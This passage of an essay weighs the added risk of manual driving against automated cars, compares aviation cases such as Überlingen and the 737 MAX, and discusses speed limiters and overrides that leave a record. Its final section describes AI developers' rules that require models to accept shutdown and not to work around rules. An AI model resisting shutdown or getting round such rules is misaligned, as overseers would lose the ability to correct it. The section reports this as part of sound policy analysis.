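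Current American figures lead to a similar result. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, puts total driving that year at 3,294 billion miles. With roughly 240 million licensed drivers, that comes to about 13,700 miles each. Lorries and buses account for some of it, so 12,000 miles is a reasonable estimate for a private driver.

The death rate was 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024, and NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 for 2025. Applying the 82% reduction that Waymo reports for injury crashes to the 2025 rate gives an automated rate of about 0.20. This assumes that deaths would fall as much as injuries on all roads. Using a 95% reduction instead would raise the added risk of manual driving by only about a sixth.

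The share of harm that falls on people other than the driver is harder to estimate. In 2024, pedestrians, cyclists and others outside motor vehicles made up 22% of traffic deaths, and including motorcyclists raises the share to 38%. The higher figure counts motorcyclists who crashed alone but leaves out passengers and people in other cars, so the true share could be higher or lower.

| Share of deaths borne by others | One added death among others per |
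|---|---|
| 22% | 42,000 driver-years |
| 38% | 24,000 driver-years |
| 50% | 18,000 driver-years |

On the middle estimate, someone who drives for 60 years has about a 1 in 400 chance of causing someone else's death that an automated car would have prevented. For 240 million drivers, that adds up to nearly 10,000 deaths a year. Injuries are far more common. At the 2024 rate of 74 injuries per 100 million miles, and assuming half the injured are other people, the average driver adds one injury to other people about every 275 years.

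The calculation assigns each death to a single driver, although two may share the blame. It also assumes that an automated car would cover the same distance as the driver, but robotaxis drive extra miles between passengers. If they drove 1.5 miles for each mile of manual driving they replaced, the middle estimate would fall from one death per 24,000 driver-years to one per 27,000.

### Careful drivers, old cars and empty roads

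Careful drivers can object here too that they are being compared with the average, because the human crash rates include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

US road deaths allow a rough estimate of the death rate for a driver who is always sober and keeps to the speed limit. In 2024, 30% of these deaths were in crashes with a drunk driver and 29% were in crashes with a speeding driver. Removing both groups would leave 41% of deaths if the groups didn't overlap, and 70% if they overlapped as much as possible. Half the average death rate is therefore a plausible assumption for such a driver.

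The age of the car matters too. In the Swiss Re comparison, Waymo's injury claims were 8% of those of human drivers generally and 10% of those of people in the newest cars, so people in the newest cars had about 20% fewer claims than average. The table's assumption that an old car is 20% worse than average is a guess. Much of an old car's extra danger is to the people inside it, who lack modern protection. The extra danger to other people comes mainly from poor brakes or the lack of automatic braking.

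A nearly empty road mainly changes who gets hurt. The table assumes other people suffer 5% of the deaths there. All rows use 12,000 miles a year and an automated rate of 0.20.

| Driver | Deaths per 100 million miles | Share borne by others | One added death among others per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.10 | 38% | 24,000 driver-years |
| Average, old car | 1.32 | 38% | 20,000 driver-years |
| Average, new car | 0.88 | 38% | 32,000 driver-years |
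| Careful | 0.55 | 38% | 62,000 driver-years |
| Careful, new car | 0.44 | 38% | 91,000 driver-years |
| Average, nearly empty road | 1.10 | 5% | 185,000 driver-years |

Driving carefully halves the death rate and cuts the added risk by more, about 60%, because the automated car's rate stays the same. A driver would have to be more than five times as safe as average to add no risk. A careful driver in a new car still has about twice the automated rate, so Bhargava and Berkey's argument for a ban would also apply to that driver. Someone who thinks small risks need no justification will give more weight to the figure of 91,000 years.

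### Between a ban and full freedom

A nationwide ban on manual driving would cover driving on freeways, in snow and in private cars, where nobody has yet shown that automation is safer. But if the estimate above is roughly right, letting everyone drive manually anywhere could eventually lead to thousands of avoidable deaths a year. Several policies fall between these extremes.

A city could close its busiest streets to manual driving while leaving other roads open. Those streets have the most pedestrians and cyclists to protect, and the evidence for automated cars is strongest on city streets. People on nearly empty roads could keep driving manually, since they add only about an eighth as much risk as the average driver. Drawing a boundary around a city centre would cost much less than building separate roads for manual cars. But someone driving in from a village would need somewhere to park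 and an affordable way to finish the journey.

Higher insurance premiums might persuade some people to drive less, and the cost of crashes gives a rough idea of how large the increase should be. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* cites a government estimate that crashes cost the United States $340 billion a year, or about 10 cents per mile driven. If automation would save 82% of this, and half of the cost falls on other people, each manually driven mile costs them about 4 cents more than an automated one. At 12,000 miles a year, that is about $500.

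Lemonade's Arizona discount of about 5 cents for each automated mile is similar to the 4-cent estimate. But Lemonade's prices also have to cover damage to the customer's own car, so the two figures measure different things. The 4-cent estimate leaves out the value of pain and lost years of life, so a charge for the full harm would be higher. Charging for risk also lets rich people endanger others as much as they like.

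Stricter licensing would target the most dangerous drivers and let careful people keep driving. Stopping all drunk driving and speeding would cut deaths by between 30% and 59%, but no licensing system would achieve that. A driving test measures how well someone drives while sober with an examiner watching, which reveals little about whether they will drive home drunk. Courts could instead require people convicted of drunk driving to use automated cars, or cars that won't start until the driver passes a breath test.

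Age would be a crude basis for licensing drivers. According to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, 28% of drivers aged 21 to 24 in fatal crashes were over the alcohol limit, compared with 7% of those aged 75 or older, but most of the younger group were still under the limit.

Assisted manual driving lets people keep driving while software prevents some of their mistakes. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one in front. These are roughly a quarter of all crashes, so it prevents about an eighth of the total. Speed limiters could prevent more. But Waymo's largest safety gains are at intersections, where it says current assistance doesn't reduce crashes much. Alex Roy wants a car that lets its owner steer but never harm anyone, which would require far more capable assistance. If assistance could halve the average driver's death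 rate, that driver would add no more risk than the careful driver in the table.

Current evidence seems to support better driver assistance in all manual cars and tougher rules for people with a record of dangerous driving. Neither measure depends on showing that automated cars are safer everywhere. Closing streets to manual driving is easier to justify in cities that already have a reliable automated service with a good safety record.

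### People who can't afford an automated car

The formula compares manual driving with an automated car that many people can't get. Waymo serves only some cities, and a robotaxi can cost far more than running an old car. At an assumed fare of $2 a mile, 12,000 miles a year would cost $24,000. Someone who can't afford that might have to give up a job if they stopped driving, so the risk they add by driving isn't needless in the sense the argument for a ban requires.

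These people would still have to pay a charge for manual driving. Poorer drivers often have older cars, so they could face the highest charges if the price depended on the car's safety. One remedy is to divide the money equally among all drivers. If the charge were 4 cents a mile and drivers averaged 12,000 miles, each would get back $480. Someone who drove only 6,000 miles would pay $240 and so gain $240 overall.

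This works well while most people still drive manually. Once half of them have switched to automated cars and stopped paying, the refund falls to $240, and a manual driver who covers 12,000 miles loses $240 a year. The refund would keep shrinking as more people switched, and the last manual drivers would include many who couldn't afford to switch.

A government could exempt people on low incomes from the charge or from a street closure, but a pedestrian faces the same danger from an exempt driver as from any other. Paying for automated rides or helping people replace their cars would cost more than an exemption but would reduce that danger. Subsidised rides would also help people who can't drive because of poverty or disability.

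## Who has the last word at the controls of a car or an aircraft

Charges and subsidies can influence who drives, but engineers still have to decide what happens when a driver's actions conflict with the machine's. Aviation has decades of experience with such conflicts. Its automatic systems are mostly much simpler than today's AI, but investigators have closely studied cases where crews disobeyed a machine's correct instructions or couldn't override its mistaken actions.

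### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision.

A controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone while his colleague rested. He noticed the danger late and told the airliner to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both planes, issued commands for the airliner to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The airliner's crew kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction, while the cargo crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the events in a 2004 report.

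TCAS works by sending the two aircraft in opposite directions. Suppose they are at the same height, 35 seconds from a collision, and after 5 seconds one crew starts to climb and the other to descend, each at 1,500 feet a minute. In the remaining 30 seconds, each aircraft moves about 750 feet.

| Airliner, told to climb | Cargo plane, told to descend | Vertical gap when they meet |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | 1,500 feet |
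| Stays level | Descends | 750 feet |
| Descends | Descends | None |

If one crew ignores TCAS, the vertical gap it is trying to create between the planes is halved, and if that crew does the opposite of what it instructs, the gap disappears even when the other crew complies. The other crew may not find out in time. Over Überlingen, TCAS instructed the cargo crew to descend faster 14 seconds after its first instruction. The airliner had started down earlier and was slightly lower, so the faster descent brought the cargo plane closer to it. TCAS could reverse its instructions, but only under conditions that this encounter didn't meet, such as a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction.

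The airliner's crew had some reason to trust the controller. Their manual described controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, although it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. But the controller's information was worse than TCAS's. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and he told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. The crew could see its lights but couldn't judge its height in the dark, and the gap was closing at about 365 metres a second. The BFU concluded that pilots in this situation have no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

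### A duty to obey

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. Japan had made a similar request that July after a near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, and ICAO changed its rules in 2003.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the current rule, requires pilots to follow TCAS immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the one TCAS gives. The controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. ICAO gives warnings about stalling, sudden wind changes and hitting the ground precedence over TCAS, because TCAS mainly deals with other aircraft.

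Pilots can still physically disobey TCAS, but they have mostly lost what Hohfeld calls the privilege of doing so. Even so, many don't follow it properly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used European radar data to check 1,176 TCAS instructions. The study's first edition found that pilots followed 38% of instructions correctly and flew in the opposite direction in 34% of cases, according to *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020), a joint statement by the pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA.

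Those figures come from a strict test of what the aircraft was doing after 8 seconds. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted 5 seconds to react needs about 8.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so even a good response can fail the test. Results were much better after 12 seconds, but Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that pilots still flew almost a third of the instructions incorrectly. Correct responses increased the distance between aircraft. A legal duty to follow TCAS evidently isn't enough on its own, so Airbus has developed an autopilot function that helps crews comply.

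### An override that pilots couldn't rely on

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes support the opposite lesson. A system called MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor, which measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air, indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

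The pilots could override MCAS by countering it with a switch on the control wheel or disabling it with two others in the cockpit. Fortune (2020) reports that Boeing and regulators had approved the design assuming that crews would recognise a malfunction and override it within seconds. According to Courthouse News, federal guidelines assumed four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. According to a congressional report quoted in Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020), Boeing had also concealed the system's existence from pilots.

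The override sometimes worked. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft flipped the two switches, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times without working out what was wrong. The Ethiopian crew did flip the switches, but at high speed they couldn't turn the manual wheel that adjusts the tail. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

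An override is therefore much less useful if people must first diagnose a fault they have never heard of, under pressure, and then overcome the machine by physical force. Before the 737 MAX could fly again, the US aviation regulator required MCAS to compare two sensors, which made errors less likely. Boeing also limited how often and how strongly the system could act, so that pilots could always counter it with the control column.

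### Limits that pilots can and can't exceed

Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to take an aircraft beyond its normal limits. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel resists when a pilot banks more steeply than 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by using more force. An Airbus A320 normally won't bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. Its computers also prevent a stall and limit how sharply the aircraft can pull up.

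A firm limit can help in an emergency. A pilot about to hit a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and climb as steeply as possible without stalling, rather than having to find the limit by feel. The case for letting pilots exceed limits is that they may need to damage an aircraft to save it. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew recovered with manoeuvres of around 5 g, twice the A320's usual limit. The manoeuvres bent the wings, but everyone survived. But a firm limit on banking might have prevented the dive, which began when the aircraft rolled over without the crew noticing.

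Firm limits also depend on good data. In 2008, false readings of a Qantas Airbus A330's angle to the airflow made its computers push the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people, even though the aircraft had three sensors for that angle. The captain pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft didn't respond at first. Airbus designs its computers to drop most of the limits and give pilots more control when they detect certain failures, but on that flight they didn't detect the false readings quickly enough.

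These cases suggest three features that should decide who has the last word.

| Feature | Favours the human | Favours the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The machine relies on few sensors, or the person can see what it misses | Several independent sensors agree, and the person can't see the danger |
| Time | The person has time to understand the problem and act | The danger will arrive before a person can assess it |
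| Coordination | A refusal affects only the person's own machine | Other people are relying on everyone to follow a joint plan |

Lack of time is a reason to give the machine the last word only if its sensors are reliable, since a fast response to false data causes an accident sooner. At an empty kerb, all three features usually favour leaving the decision to the wheelchair user, who can see the kerb, has time to think and doesn't have to coordinate with anyone else.

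Drivers mostly avoid each other without a joint plan, so they are seldom in the position of the pilots over Überlingen. That could change if automated cars start coordinating which one goes first at a junction. A driver who took the wheel partway through the manoeuvre could then endanger someone whose car was following the plan.

### From a driver's override to no driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that binds most European countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it. The treaty's members amended it to accommodate automation. From 23 March 2016, a system could take over driving tasks if it met UN vehicle regulations "or can be overridden or switched off by the driver", as International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention* explains. Because of the "or", the treaty never required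 an off-switch in every case, but a country could still require one. Germany, for example, requires highly automated cars with a driver to let that driver override or deactivate the system at any time.

A later amendment, which took effect in July 2022, removed the need for a human driver. The UK government (2021) explained in a memorandum that the new Article 34 bis treats the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. The article applies only within the country concerned, so each country can decide whether to allow cars without a driver. The article does not give passengers a right to take over.

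Someone may still be able to intervene in a driverless vehicle. Germany's 2021 law on such vehicles requires a human supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle remotely. A passenger in a Waymo taxi can request a stop but can't steer. Being able to stop and get out protects people from being carried somewhere against their will, and requires much less skill than driving.

In June 2026, UN News (2026) reported that a new UN regulation for automated driving would take effect about a month later. The regulation requires automated systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver and to record safety-relevant data. In January, UN delegates also endorsed standards for cars that still need an attentive driver, according to the ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). These standards let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without asking the driver to confirm.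 The driver can still take over, but has to notice a problem after the car has begun the manoeuvre.

### Speed limits and drunk drivers

Lawmakers have been more cautious about machines that enforce the law against the driver. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which reads the local limit from signs or a map. It may warn the driver or slow the car, but the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator. Drivers can also switch it off, though it comes back on the next time they start the car.

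Several American states went further in 2025 and passed laws requiring repeat dangerous speeders to fit limiters, according to Hurd's *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (2026). Judges in Virginia can now order one for drivers caught at 100 miles an hour (Carscoops, *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia?*, 2026). Illinois followed in June 2026 with a law that applies after two offences in a year (Miletich, *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*). By December, New York's measure was also law, and legislators in Michigan were preparing a bill. *New York advocates and lawmakers honored for work on speed-limiter law* (2026) describes the New York campaign.

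These laws fit the limited right to opt out. They restrict people whose conduct has shown that they endanger others. A limiter is also milder than taking away a licence, because the driver can still get to work.

In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects impairment and prevents or limits driving. The rule would affect everyone who drives a new car, impaired or not. NHTSA asked for comments and technical information in early 2024, and the final rule was due that November. As of December 2026 the agency has not issued it, so carmakers don't have to install the technology.

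| Measure | Who has the last word | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, Article 34 bis | The automated system, where national law allows it | In force |
| EU speed assistance | The driver | Compulsory in all new cars |
| Limiters for repeat speeders | The limiter, for the people covered | Law in several US states |
| Impaired-driver detection | The car, if it detects impairment | No final US rule |

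Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes. Suppose American drivers start 500 million journeys a day and the technology stops a sober driver on one journey in 10,000. It would strand 50,000 people a day, some in places where it isn't safe to wait. Most would have done nothing wrong, unlike drivers ordered by a court to use a limiter.

### Should anyone make law-breaking impossible?

Unlike a speeding fine, a speed limiter with no override gives the driver no choice about whether to obey. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), the legal scholar Michael Rich called such technologies "impossibility structures". He favored weighing their benefits to potential victims against their drawbacks case by case.

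One objection is that breaking a rule is sometimes right. A woman who has had two glasses of wine may need to drive away from a wildfire. A court can hear what happened and excuse her afterwards, but a car that won't start can't allow for an emergency its designers didn't foresee. Speeding is harder to defend. Driving ten miles to a hospital at 80 miles an hour instead of 60 saves two and a half minutes and puts everyone on the road at greater risk. That could matter to someone who has stopped breathing, but it won't help most patients.

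The machine may also be wrong about the facts or the law. A map might give a motorway the speed limit of a side road beneath it, and a car that slowed sharply to meet that limit could cause a crash. A driver can appeal an unfair fine, but an appeal comes too late for someone who has already been harmed because their car would not move.

The objection about bad laws has more to do with politics than driving. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955, her arrest helped start a boycott. She could not have refused if the bus had physically enforced segregation. People who break a law openly can show others that it is unjust, and prosecutors, juries and courts can decline to enforce it. A machine that enforced the law perfectly would remove these checks. This is a good reason to be wary of such machines where governments use them to control protest, speech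 or movement, but a much weaker reason to oppose one that enforces a limit of 30 miles an hour outside a school.

The legal theorist Roger Brownsword uses an imaginary golf club to raise another worry. The club first asks members not to drive their carts over the greens, then watches them with cameras, and finally fits the carts with a device that stops them before they reach the greens. This protects the greens but leaves members no occasion to respect them, which resembles Harris's complaint about the God Machine. Brownsword worries less about any one device than about a society that replaces so many of its rules this way that people get little practice in acting well. Putting limiters on the cars of a few convicted speeders wouldn't create such a society.

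Greater accuracy weakens some of these objections. One German legal scholar has argued that common objections to such systems, including that they affect too many innocent people, will weaken as AI improves. The scholar therefore looks for a defence in a "right to violate the law". That name is broader than the argument needs. Emergencies and unjust laws justify some violations, and a person can need the ability to break a rule without having a right to break it whenever they like.

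### Overrides that leave a record

A car could block most traffic violations by default, let the driver override the block by a deliberate action, and record the override. The driver would have to explain it only if it caused harm or formed part of a pattern. Drivers could then override the car in an emergency or when it makes a mistake. They could also disobey a bad law and accept the consequences, as they can with other laws.

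An American pilot facing an emergency may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send the regulator a written report if it asks for one. For cars, a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping requires the vehicle to record when a driver overrides the system by steering, braking or accelerating.

Recording each override deters people from overriding a speed limiter merely because they are late, and it helps engineers find mistakes. If 200 drivers override the limiter on the same stretch of road in a week, the map is probably wrong.

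An insurer, employer or government could learn a great deal about where and how someone drives from a record of every override. Drivers might avoid a justified override because they feared having to defend it. They might also give insurers access to the record in return for a discount, which could begin the unravelling that Peppet describes. The record should therefore stay in the car and be deleted after a short time unless there is a crash or a court order, and the law should forbid insurers to use it for pricing.

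A record also cannot undo a death. Penalties after the event have already failed to stop someone with a long history of dangerous speeding, so a stricter limiter makes sense for that person. An override button also makes little sense for a drunk driver, whose judgement is impaired. A better option might let the car move at walking pace to a safe place, or connect the driver to a person who can release the car in an emergency.

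### Human control over AI models

AI developers have begun to write similar priorities into rules for their models. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The new version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

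Both documents are mainly about keeping models under the control of the people who develop, deploy or use them, and the person affected by a decision may not be one of those people. If a bank ran its loan system on a model that followed either document perfectly, its staff could stop the model at any moment, but an applicant would still need a legal right to make the staff stop it.
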